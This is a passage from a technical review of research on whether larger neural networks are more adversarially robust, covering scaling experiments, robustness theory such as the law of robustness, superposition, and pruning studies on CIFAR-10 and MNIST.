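Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) ran the most systematic test of model size in this period, in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They adversarially trained wide residual networks at four depths and three widths, once with CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 additional images. They stopped training each network early using separate validation images, then tested it at ε = 8/255 with attacks that included the two PGD versions from AutoAttack. Each cell below gives robust accuracy in percent, first without the extra images and then with them. The width factor is the number of filters relative to a standard narrow network.

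| Layers | Width factor 10 | Width factor 15 | Width factor 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.8 / 58.4 | 51.8 / 59.8 | 51.8 / 59.9 |
| 34 | 51.2 / 58.5 | 51.1 / 59.6 | 52.9 / 60.9 |
| 40 | 51.9 / 59.5 | 52.2 / 60.4 | 53.2 / 61.0 |
| 46 | 52.0 / 59.4 | 52.7 / 60.6 | 53.2 / 61.1 |

The smallest network has 36 million weights and the largest about 262 million. That sevenfold increase added 2.4 points without the extra images and 2.7 points with them. Ten training runs of the smallest network varied by about 0.2 points, so the overall trend is clear but many differences between neighbouring cells are not.

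Extra parameters often helped more when they added depth rather than width. The network with 46 layers and width factor 15 has almost the same number of weights as the one with 28 layers and width factor 20, about 147 million, and takes about as long to train. The deeper network scored 0.96 points higher without extra images and 0.66 points higher with them. Without extra images, the 46-layer network at width factor 10 matched the 28-layer one at width factor 20 with fewer than half the weights, but it fell half a point behind when both were trained on the extra images.

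Extra data made a larger difference than either width or depth. The extra images came from a large web collection without reliable labels, so Gowal and colleagues labeled them with a conventional classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The smallest network gained 7.6 points from these images and beat the largest network trained without them by 5.2 points. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that a shortage of data limits robust classification. But the larger networks gained at least as much from the new images as the smaller ones, so size still mattered.

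The images also had to resemble those in CIFAR-10. In a separate test, Gowal and colleagues ranked candidate images by how confidently a classifier assigned them to a CIFAR-10 class. Raising the number of images from 200,000 to 500,000 increased robust accuracy from 57.3 to 59.1 percent, but using a million reduced it to 58.9 percent, probably because the lower-ranked images were less relevant.

Their best model combined TRADES, a smoother activation function, extra images and weight averaging, in which the tested model uses a running average of the weights from training instead of the final ones. With 70 layers and 267 million weights, it reached 65.9 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. A 28-layer network with 36 million weights reached 62.8 percent with largely the same recipe. The extra size added about 3 points, while the improved recipe had raised the smaller network's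 accuracy by more than 4. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, weight averaging alone, which adds no capacity, gained about 1.4 points, compared with 1.0 for doubling the width of the 28-layer network.

Gowal and colleagues disagreed with Rice and colleagues about TRADES. Gowal's group used stronger attacks and applied early stopping to both methods, and found that TRADES beat plain adversarial training, 51.9 percent to 50.8 percent.

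### Capacity in early and late layers

The grid scaled whole networks up or down. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang and colleagues instead changed one part at a time. A wide residual network has three stages, each with half the image resolution and twice as many filters as the one before. Because the number of filters doubles, the last stage of their 34-layer starting network holds about three quarters of its 46 million weights, so scaling up such a network adds most of the new weights near the output.

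The starting network, a standard design, has three stages with five blocks of layers each. Huang and colleagues tried one, three, five, seven and nine blocks in each stage, which gives 125 combinations, and adversarially trained all of them on CIFAR-10. Under 20-step PGD, some networks with more than 80 million weights were less robust than some with 20 million. Among those with about 20 million, robust accuracy varied by about 6 points depending on how the blocks were divided among the stages. The five most robust networks all had one or three blocks in the last stage. The best network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third. It had half the weights of the starting network, which ranked 45th.

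Tests on single stages showed the same pattern. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages reduced robustness, while removing them from the last stage increased it. Narrowing the last stage from a width factor of 10 to 4 worked slightly better than making it shallower. It cut the network to 17 million weights and raised robust accuracy from about 52 to about 54 percent. But deleting the last stage lowered robust accuracy by 2 percentage points, and making it both very narrow and very shallow removed the gain.

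Total size still mattered once the network had this shape. Huang and colleagues scaled all three widths together while keeping the narrow last stage:

| Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 80.6 | 50.9 |
| 4.3 | 84.3 | 54.1 |
| 17.1 | 87.0 | 55.0 |
| 68.1 | 88.1 | 55.4 |

The first fourfold increase gained 3.2 points and the last only 0.4. A network with 4.3 million weights did better under PGD than the standard network, which has more than ten times as many.

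Huang and colleagues compared a standard network with 66 million weights with a reshaped one with 68 million, stopping training early for both. The reshaped network led by 2.3 points under PGD but by only 0.9 under AutoAttack. Its lead under AutoAttack was 1.6 points when both were trained with TRADES and 0.6 when both were trained with 500,000 extra images. Since they ranked the 125 networks by PGD alone, the order near the top is uncertain. Reshaping also helped other designs. A VGG network, an older type without shortcuts, gained 0.8 points under AutoAttack after reshaping removed more than a third of its weights.

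To explain the pattern, Huang and colleagues measured how far a network's outputs moved relative to the size of an adversarial perturbation, an empirical version of the Lipschitz constant. Narrowing the last stage lowered this ratio for the whole network, while narrowing the first stage lowered it only at that stage's output, and later layers offset the reduction. They suggest that the last stage matters more because it is closest to the output, but they did not test this explanation separately.

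### Accuracy and stability

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly and no permitted perturbation changes that label. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured these two conditions separately in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* They measured the second as "perturbation stability", which is the share of images, correctly labelled or not, whose predicted label stays the same under attack. A network that gives every image the same label, as the small MNIST networks of 2017 did, has perfect stability but low accuracy.

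The two conditions correspond to two terms in the training objective,

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L(\theta,x_i,y_i) + \lambda \max_{\delta\in S}\big(L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)-L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the loss on clean images, and the second, weighted by λ, is the extra loss that an attacker can cause. When λ = 1, the clean losses cancel, leaving the objective of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES has the same structure but measures the change in the network's output instead of the change in loss.

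Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at three widths with TRADES, three times per setting, and attacked them with 20-step PGD. These are their average results in percent for the usual λ of 6 and for a λ of 18:

| λ | Width factor | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 76.3 | 69.3 | 47.8 |
| 6 | 5 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 54.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 84.9 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
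| 18 | 1 | 70.1 | 74.6 | 47.0 |
| 18 | 5 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 55.4 |
| 18 | 10 | 82.2 | 72.0 | 56.4 |

At either λ, wider networks are more accurate on clean images but less stable. At λ = 6, the two effects roughly cancel when the width factor doubles from 5 to 10. At λ = 18, the widest network performs best. The best λ found rose with width, from 9 to 12 to 18.

Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbation, but their measure of stability exaggerates this because it also counts images that a network gets wrong both before and after the attack. At λ = 6, such images make up 21.5 percent of the total for the narrowest network and 13.1 percent for the widest. This 8.4-point drop is larger than the 2.1-point drop in overall stability. Among images that each network labels correctly before the attack, the widest still labels 64 percent correctly under attack and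 the narrowest 63 percent.

The evidence that wider networks are less stable is stronger with the 2017 objective. At λ = 1, the narrowest network keeps 62 percent of its correct labels under attack and the widest keeps 59 percent. Robust accuracy is 48.0 percent at width factor 1, 50.9 at 5 and 50.1 at 10. Doubling λ changes these figures to 47.4, 54.1 and 55.8 percent, so the widest network gains almost 6 points and becomes the most robust. Mądry and colleagues used λ = 1 for both of their CIFAR-10 networks, which is another reason their 2.1-point gain may understate how much width can improve robustness.

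The paper's theory links stability to the Lipschitz constant. An attacker limited to perturbations of size at most ε can raise the loss at an image by at most εK, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the loss near that image. For fully connected networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values, Wu and colleagues prove that K is at most of the order of √(mH), where m is the width and H the depth. Making the network ten times wider therefore raises the bound by a factor of about 3.2.

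Since this is only an upper bound, measurements are better evidence. Wu and colleagues tracked the largest input gradient across the steps of a ten-step attack during training and found that it was generally larger in wider networks. Huang and colleagues later found the same relation with their own measure.

The remedy is to give the second term more weight as the network gets wider. Searching for the best λ on a large network takes a lot of computing time, so Wu and colleagues search on a very narrow one and record the ratio of the clean loss to the extra loss under attack at the end of training. When they train the wide network, they raise λ if the ratio is below the recorded value and lower it if the ratio is above. For width factor 10, this procedure chose a λ of 16.4 and reached 56.5 percent robust accuracy in 50 hours of GPU time. A full search took 192 hours and reached 56.4 percent.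 Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, the method scored 54.7 percent, against 53.1 for the published TRADES model of the same size, so part of the improvement remains.

### Width without adversarial training

All these networks were adversarially trained. Lee and Chandrakasan instead trained small convolutional networks of several widths on clean CIFAR-10 images, to measure how much gradient masking inflates the apparent benefit of width. They attacked the networks with PGD, limiting perturbations to a Euclidean length of 1.0. The network with 16 times the base width was 10.14 percentage points more accurate under attack than the narrowest.

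They then aimed the attack at the second most likely class to correct for near-zero losses, and also corrected it for non-differentiable operations. With the same number of gradient computations, the wide network's advantage shrank from 10.14 points to 0.41.

Wide networks benefited more from the faulty attack because their loss was more often close to zero. In networks trained without a penalty on large weights, correcting for this alone reduced accuracy under attack by 3.8 points at four times the base width and by 19.6 points at 16 times.

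Reducing capacity by pruning gave a similar result. Lee and Chandrakasan removed weights step by step from a large conventionally trained network until 7.5 percent remained. Under the ordinary attack, accuracy fell by more than 25 points, which seemed to show that the network needed its capacity to be robust. Under the corrected attack, accuracy fell by less than 1 point.

The size of the error depended on the attack and the dataset, and the 10-point case was the most extreme. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, width made little difference before the corrections, which sometimes widened the gap. Even so, the corrections undermine the claim that capacity alone gives some protection, for which the main evidence in 2017 was a 5.2-point advantage under FGSM.

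The 2017 results for PGD-trained networks are much less susceptible to this problem. When Lee and Chandrakasan applied their corrections to an adversarially trained network, its accuracy under PGD fell only from 65.6 to 64.8 percent. Gowal and colleagues also found that larger networks had an advantage under attacks that included a loss unaffected by the scale of a network's scores. The corrections are irrelevant to the collapse of the small MNIST networks, which is visible without any attack, and to the failure of FGSM training against PGD.

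Weak attacks can overstate the robustness of adversarially trained networks too. Gowal and colleagues trained their 267-million-weight network with MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified examples, and measured 71.1 percent robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Stronger attacks reduced it to 60.6 percent, a drop several times larger than any gain from size in their grid.

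## Theories of why robustness might need more parameters

Unlike a failed training run, a proof can show that a small network cannot be robust, at least for a task simple enough to analyse. Since 2018, theorists have proved several results about what robustness requires. Some support Madry et al.'s 2017 claim that robustness needs more capacity, some suggest that the problem is a shortage of data instead, and one shows that extra parameters do harm.

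### Tasks where simple classifiers cannot be robust

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) separated three reasons why robust classifiers might be hard to obtain. Learning one might take more data or more computation, or the classifier itself might have to be more complex. Nakkiran constructed tasks where the last reason provably holds, to show that it can be enough on its own.

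In one task, the label is +1 or −1, and each coordinate of the input equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. The simple classifiers are linear and take the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates. On clean inputs with 40,000 coordinates, an unweighted sum averages 800 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of about 200, so it has the wrong sign about three times in 100,000. But an attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.5 can move the sum by 20,000.

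Using fewer coordinates reduces how much an attacker can change the classifier's total, but it also leaves the classifier with less evidence. A classifier that reads a single coordinate withstands the attack but is right only 51 percent of the time. One that sums k coordinates is right under attack only when more than three quarters of them agree with the label, which becomes rarer as k grows. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier has substantial error under this attack.

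A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes the attack completely, so its error is as small as on clean inputs. Robustness therefore requires extra complexity here, but only a little. The robust MNIST network of 2017 had learned a similar step, cutting off pixels below a brightness threshold.

In another of Nakkiran's tasks, robust classification can take exponential time. The input is a string of n bits plus one extra number, which is ε if the label is 1 and 0 if the label is 0. The label can also be computed from the bits with a fixed rule g. A classifier that uses only the extra number has perfect accuracy on clean inputs, but an attacker can erase that number with a change of about ε, so a robust classifier has to compute g. If g is a random table of zeros and ones, computing it takes time exponential in n, and any faster classifier does barely better than guessing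 under attack.

Nakkiran concedes that such a rule is unlikely to occur in nature, but notes that a rule merely too hard for networks of a certain size would have the same effect on those networks. These examples prove that robustness can require more capacity whatever the training method, but they don't show whether recognising photographs is such a task.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result that covers almost any kind of model, including deep networks. Suppose a model with p parameters trains on n examples, each with d input coordinates, and that the labels are partly random. The noise level is the squared error that even the best possible predictor would have. If the model's training error is below the noise level by a fixed margin, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

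$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where the symbol ≳ hides constants, logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the margin and the noise.

The theorem needs two further assumptions. The parameters must not be extremely large, because a single real number of unlimited size could encode a whole list of functions. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on almost all inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

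The proof starts with one fixed function f and random labels of +1 and −1. To fit them, f must output +1 on about half the training points and −1 on the rest. But isoperimetry makes f nearly constant, so at least one of the two outputs has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that f fits all n points is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). If the model can represent N different functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N·exp(−nd/L²). Rounding p parameters to a fine grid makes log N about p, up to logarithmic factors. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law. Fitting the labels smoothly thus takes about nd parameters, compared with about n to fit them at all.

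CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. With the constants dropped, the bound for a network with 46 million weights is √(154/46), or about 1.8. Pruning 90 percent of the weights leaves 4.6 million and raises the bound to about 5.8.

These two numbers are of little use for judging real networks. They assume inputs rescaled to a length of about 1, and no two points on a sphere of that radius are more than 2 apart. Any function that outputs +1 at one point and −1 at another therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. The numbers also leave out constants. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives explicit ones, which shrink both figures by a factor of at least 512 with typical normalisation. The scaling is still useful, and it implies that removing 90 percent of the weights raises the bound to about 3.2 times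 its original value.

Even the scaling depends on isoperimetry. Peter studied inputs with heavier tails, for which large deviations from the average are more common. The original law still holds for these inputs if p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times n, or about 3 million for CIFAR-10. Above that limit, the guarantee can weaken. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption, which removes the dimension d from the bound. The table shows each version of the bound for CIFAR-10, without constants or logarithmic factors.

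| Assumption about the inputs | Bound on L when p is much larger than n | 46 million weights | 4.6 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | √(nd/p) | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Heavier, exponential tails | n√d/p | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Inputs within a bounded region | √(n/p) | 0.03 | 0.1 |

Only the first row gives values above the trivial bound of 1. Bubeck and Sellke argue that isoperimetry holds fairly widely, including on some curved surfaces of lower dimension, but they do not show that it holds for photographs.

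### Why large models get no guarantee

The law is a lower bound on L, so a small network that fits noisy labels must be steep somewhere, but a large network can be just as steep. Peter cites a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues of two simplified types of network. Random features models, two-layer networks whose first layer stays at its random starting weights, remained sensitive to perturbations at every size. The other type reached the smoothness the law permits once p was about nd.

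Bubeck and Sellke also show that about nd parameters are enough for some smooth function to fit the data. Their function has a small bump at each training point, whose height equals that point's label, and is zero elsewhere. Storing n points, each with d coordinates and a label, takes n(d + 1) numbers. On a high-dimensional sphere, though, nearly every new point is far from all the training points, so the function returns zero there and cannot classify it.

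The Lipschitz constant is a crude measure of robustness because it is the steepest slope anywhere, even where no real input lies. A small network can also avoid the law's limit by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping prevents this fitting, and cite experiments by Rice and colleagues as confirmation.

For compressed models, the most informative step in the proof is counting the functions. Choosing which weights to prune can also fit the data, so the count has to include the possible pruning masks. If one in ten of 46 million weights is kept, specifying the mask takes about 4.7 bits per remaining weight. Bubeck and Sellke show that this freedom changes the bound by at most a logarithmic factor. Kumar, Luo and Sellke refined the count in 2024, according to Peter, by including only the information that the mask carries about the training data.

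Distillation does not avoid the law either, since the law applies to the student's own parameter count, and a larger teacher improves the student's bound only logarithmically. On this argument, the number of stored bits matters as well as the number of weights, because quantisation keeps every parameter but reduces the number of functions the network can represent. Going from 32 to 4 bits per weight cuts the largest possible log N by a factor of eight, which could raise the bound by up to 2.8 times. Pruning seven of every eight weights raises it by about as much.

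### The comparison with MNIST

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the 2017 MNIST experiments, calling the exercise "highly speculative". MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, but neighbouring pixels vary together, so Bubeck and Sellke replaced 784 with an effective dimension between 15 and 150. The law then requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters, whereas the classical rule of one parameter per training example would predict only tens of thousands. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to about 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 percent at 3 million.

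The law's prediction comes closer than the classical rule's, but it spans a tenfold range, which makes a close match easier. The comparison also treats a few percent of test error as the noise level and applies a theorem about Euclidean distance to perturbations measured pixel by pixel. It takes robust test accuracy as a sign of low training error and a small Lipschitz constant, although the theorem does not cover test accuracy. The jump at 200,000 parameters is a poor benchmark because changes in training can move it. Liu and colleagues made smaller networks trainable by raising ε gradually, and Ye and colleagues obtained a robust network of the smallest size by pruning a larger one.

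Bubeck and Sellke applied the same reasoning to ImageNet and estimated that a good robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. At the time, researchers were training robust networks with 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

### Fitting the training set and classifying new inputs

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, studied robust error directly instead of through the Lipschitz constant. They assumed that inputs from different classes are some minimum distance apart and that the attacker's perturbations are small enough for a perfectly robust classifier to exist. Under these conditions, a network with about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can classify every training example robustly. They also proved that, in the worst case, this requires at least on the order of √(nd) parameters.

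Robust accuracy on new inputs can require a network whose size grows exponentially with the input dimension d, even if a linear classifier can separate the clean classes perfectly.

The proof uses a grid of points in d − 1 coordinates. It sets the last coordinate of each point slightly above or slightly below one half, and the label records which. A flat boundary at one half separates the classes, but an attacker can move every point onto that boundary. A robust classifier therefore has to label each point from its grid position alone, and the labels can follow any pattern. With five grid points along each axis, there are about 2 million positions when d = 10 and about 19 trillion when d = 20. A network's size limits the number of label patterns it can produce on the grid, so the required size grows exponentially with d, even if the network may mislabel a small share of the positions.

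If the data lie on a surface with k dimensions, the required size is roughly exponential in k instead of d. This greatly reduces the required size when k is small, and estimates of k for MNIST are around 10. But Li and colleagues proved that some exponential growth in k is unavoidable in the worst case.

They conjecture that real networks have low robust test accuracy because of limits on what they can express (the approximation error in the earlier split), not because of weak training algorithms. The proof supports this only for the hardest arrangement of labels, and categories such as cats and lorries are presumably more regular than random labels on a grid. The results of Gowal and colleagues also count against the conjecture as an explanation for CIFAR-10. Their smallest network gained 7.6 points of robust accuracy from extra images with no added parameters, so it could already represent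 a better classifier than the one it had learned without them.

### Too few examples

In the two-cloud Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with √d, however large the model is. The learner has to estimate the centre of each cloud, and with little data its best estimate of every coordinate is close to zero. If all the estimated coordinates are smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from an input. Based on its data, the learner then cannot distinguish the two classes, so no classifier can beat guessing on average.

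With enough examples, their average is an accurate enough estimate that a linear classifier built from it is robust to the attack. This classifier has only d weights, so capacity is never the obstacle in this task, unlike in Nakkiran's.

The theorem describes how the need for data grows with dimension, but it does not establish how many photographs a robust classifier needs. The absolute numbers in its bound can be small. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with a noise variance of √d and an ε as large as the typical coordinate of a cloud's centre, the lower bound rules out robust learning only from about four examples or fewer.

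Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a task with binary coordinates, almost the same as Nakkiran's first task. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. Adding a nonlinear step, a threshold that sets each coordinate to +1 or −1, reduces the number of examples needed for robustness to one.

They tested this on MNIST by replacing a network's first layer with a fixed layer of two thresholds. The modified network had less capacity, since the original layer could have learned the same thresholds, but it needed significantly fewer training images to become robust. On CIFAR-10, where pixels are not close to black or white, the thresholds made no significant difference. The MNIST result shows that a less flexible network can be easier to make robust if its design suits the data.

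### Extra parameters that do harm

*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) describes a setting where more parameters make an adversarially trained model worse. Hassani and Javanmard studied random features models, in which training adjusts only the second layer. The model learns to predict a number that depends linearly on the input, plus noise, while an attacker moves each input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. They derived an exact formula for the error under attack in the limit where the numbers of examples, input coordinates and parameters all grow in proportion. Simulations with 300 examples in 100 dimensions matched the formula closely.

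When the attack strength ε is close to zero, the error follows the familiar double descent curve and is lowest for infinitely large models. With stronger attacks, the best size is often finite. When there are 100 or more examples per input coordinate and ε is 0.1, the formula gives an error that rises steadily as parameters are added. When ε is 1 or more, the adversarially trained model does worse at every size than a model that always predicts zero.

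An attack with ε = 1 is very strong here, so the last result is less bad than it sounds. The attack can shift even a perfect predictor's output by as much as the true values typically vary. Without noise, a perfect predictor would have an average squared error of 1 under this attack, the same as always predicting zero.

The finding is consistent with the law of robustness, which applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. As Hassani and Javanmard point out, a robust model may do better if it fits the training labels less closely, and a small model that leaves some training error can have a small Lipschitz constant. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that wider networks are less stable. But the first layer of a random features model is not trained, so the model cannot learn anything like the MNIST thresholds. Gowal and colleagues trained every layer of their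 networks and stopped training early, and they found that robust accuracy generally rose with network size.

### In-context learning

In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) proved a robustness guarantee that improves with capacity, but for a different kind of attack. They studied in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Their model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism language models use to combine information from different words. Each task is a linear regression with its own vector of d coefficients, and the prompt contains N solved examples. The attacker changes the distribution of tasks by at most a distance ρ.

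Their theorem bounds the worst expected error by

$$\text{error without attack} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

where m is the dimension of each attention head, their measure of capacity. Because this is an upper bound on error, it does promise something to larger models. If the second term dominates, the shift that a model can tolerate grows with √m. The third term does not shrink as m grows, so with a fixed number of examples the bound cannot guarantee unlimited tolerance.

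Zhang and colleagues used Lean, a program that verifies proofs, to check the derivation from stated axioms. The dependence on the head dimension m comes from an assumption about how the model's sensitivity scales with m. Their lemma on sensitivity includes the number of examples and the strength of regularisation, but not m. In another lemma, the trained model performs exact ridge regression, a statistical method whose predictions do not depend on m either. The theorem therefore shows what follows if larger heads make a model less sensitive, but does not explain why they would.

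Experiments on synthetic regression tasks used values of m from 4 to 1,024 and data that were noisier and less regular than the theorem assumes. The tolerated shift grew as m to the power 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5, so it rose about 12-fold over that range instead of 16-fold. Larger models also needed fewer extra examples to withstand a given shift. The number of extra examples still grew with ρ², but the coefficient fell from about 1,195 at m = 16 to 675 at m = 256.

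### Features that share dimensions

All these results measure capacity in absolute terms. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) measure it relative to what the network has to represent. A network can store a feature, such as the evidence for one class, as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. If it stores more features than the layer has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others.

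When a network stores four classes in two dimensions, an attacker can exploit the interference between them. If the directions for classes 1 to 4 are right, up, left and down, evidence for class 3 cancels evidence for class 1, and evidence for class 4 cancels evidence for class 2. An input with evidence of 0.60 for class 1, 0.50 for class 2 and none for the others gets scores of 0.60 and 0.50 for the first two classes, so the network correctly answers class 1. The attacker then changes three of these values by 0.04, lowering class 1 to 0.56 and raising class 2 to 0.54 and class 3 to 0.04. Class 1 still has the most evidence, but its score is now 0.56 − 0.04 = 0.52, so class 2 wins with 0.54. With four dimensions, the scores would equal the evidence and the answer would still be class 1.

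Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on a task of this type, in which the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When they kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily. The perturbations PGD found closely matched those the geometry predicts, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction.

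Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output and tested whether the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between class directions cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples. They say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

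A layer's width can also overstate the number of dimensions it uses. In networks with 384 dimensions and no narrow layer, 29 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation, and a stronger penalty on large weights reduced that number to 6. The correlation between overlap and attack rose from 0.14 to 0.79, much as it did when the researchers narrowed the layer directly.

This account is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that narrowing the last stage of a CIFAR-10 network made it more robust, because the narrowed stage still had far more dimensions than the ten classes required. If the account is right, compression should do harm when a network loses dimensions but still has to represent as many features. Removing the same number of weights should matter less if the network keeps its dimensions or if the task needs only a few features.

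## Pruning robust image classifiers, 2018 to 2024

A pruned network has one size during training and a smaller size afterwards. Experiments that vary only width or depth cannot separate the effects of these two sizes, because each network keeps all its weights. If a robust classifier needs many parameters to represent its decision boundary, pruning should destroy its robustness. If the extra parameters mainly make a good solution easier to find during training, a pruned network may stay robust even when a network trained at the smaller size from the start does not become robust.

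The usual procedure is to train a large network, remove the weights or filters that seem least useful, and fine-tune the rest. Most researchers prune by magnitude, removing the weights closest to zero.

### Pruning without adversarial training

Two studies found different effects of pruning on the robustness of networks that had not been trained on adversarial examples. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, pruned a small convolutional network on MNIST as far as they could without losing clean accuracy. With 98 percent of its weights removed, it still labelled 99.0 percent of clean digits correctly, but its accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.1 fell from 70.3 to 47.1 percent. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, pruned four networks in many small rounds, retraining them after each, and found that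 robustness rose with sparsity up to a threshold and then fell.

The two studies tested partly different levels of sparsity. Wang and colleagues reported results for networks pruned nearly as far as clean accuracy allows, and Guo and colleagues also warned against pruning that far. But their results conflict even at similar sparsity. Guo and colleagues tested a published fully connected MNIST network with 98.2 percent of its weights pruned. Its accuracy under FGSM attack was 38.2 percent, compared with 26.6 percent for the dense original.

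The same pruned network looked less robust under DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The average Euclidean length of that perturbation fell from 1.39 to 1.11. The choice of attack can therefore determine whether the same network appears more or less robust.

Guo and colleagues used FGSM, a randomised version of it, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but not PGD. Carlini–Wagner is a strong attack, so their result does not depend only on weak ones. Wang and colleagues did use PGD. At ε = 0.3, it reduced accuracy to 0.3 percent in the dense network and zero in the pruned one, so there was almost no robustness for pruning to change.

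Later studies did not settle the matter. *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (Jordao and Pedrini, 2021) removed filters and layers and concluded that pruning improves robustness. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023), a review of this literature, points out that neither Jordao and Pedrini nor Guo and colleagues reported results for PGD. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) included PGD and found that removing 10 to 50 percent of filters made little difference. However, it tested the pruned networks on adversarial examples built for the original network, which is a weaker test than attacking each pruned network directly.

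Some of the reported differences may come from gradient masking, which accounted for nearly all the apparent loss of robustness from pruning in Lee and Chandrakasan's undefended network.

Guo and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason for sparsity to improve robustness. They proved that if weights are pruned at random, an upper bound on the network's local Lipschitz constant falls, on average, as sparsity rises. But the bound falls in their proof because greater sparsity makes random pruning more likely to switch off every unit in the last hidden layer, which leaves the network perfectly stable but useless. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a working pruned network to be more robust.

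### Pruning during adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks have more robustness to lose, so they are a better test of pruning. Wang and colleagues trained their MNIST network on a mixture of clean and PGD examples, then pruned it. Accuracy under PGD fell from 92.5 percent in the dense network to 92.0 percent with 85 percent of the weights removed, and to 90.6 percent with 94 percent removed. They noted that Madry and colleagues could not train networks of similar size to the pruned ones from scratch.

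Ye and colleagues made that comparison directly by training small networks alone and also pruning larger ones to the same size. They combined pruning with adversarial training, so that the network could adapt before it lost any filters. Their method keeps a second copy of each layer's weights, z, which always satisfies the size limit. It alternates between two steps:

- It updates the full weights θ on PGD examples, using the adversarial loss plus a penalty, (ρ/2)‖θ − z + u‖², that pulls θ towards the small copy. Here u is a running total of past differences between θ and z.
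- It resets z to the closest set of weights to θ + u that satisfies the limit. For filter pruning, this means keeping the filters with the largest weights and setting the others to zero.

As θ approaches z, the final cut removes less and less that the network still uses.

The table shows results for ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10. The width-1 network has a sixteenth as many filters per layer as the largest network, width 16, and so roughly 1/256 as many weights. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD, in percent.

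| Final width | Trained alone | Pruned from width 16 during training | Pruned from width 16 afterwards, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.16 / 34.40 | 64.17 / 37.99 | 60.26 / 36.18 |
| 2 | 71.16 / 42.45 | 71.80 / 42.86 | 69.47 / 42.14 |
| 4 | 77.35 / 44.99 | 78.85 / 47.19 | 78.59 / 46.17 |
| 8 | 77.26 / 47.28 | 81.83 / 48.00 | 80.79 / 46.40 |
| 16 | 82.71 / 49.31 | – | – |

At width 1, pruning during training gave 3.6 points more robust accuracy than training the small network alone. Pruning after training gave half that gain. But the pruned network was still 11.3 points below the full one, so removing filters eliminated most of the benefit of width.

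The advantage was also uneven. At width 2, pruning during training gained only 0.4 points, which may be chance, since Ye and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs. Pruning after training did slightly worse than training alone at widths 2 and 8. At least on CIFAR-10 with this architecture, these results do not support their general conclusion that pruning is essential for a small robust network.

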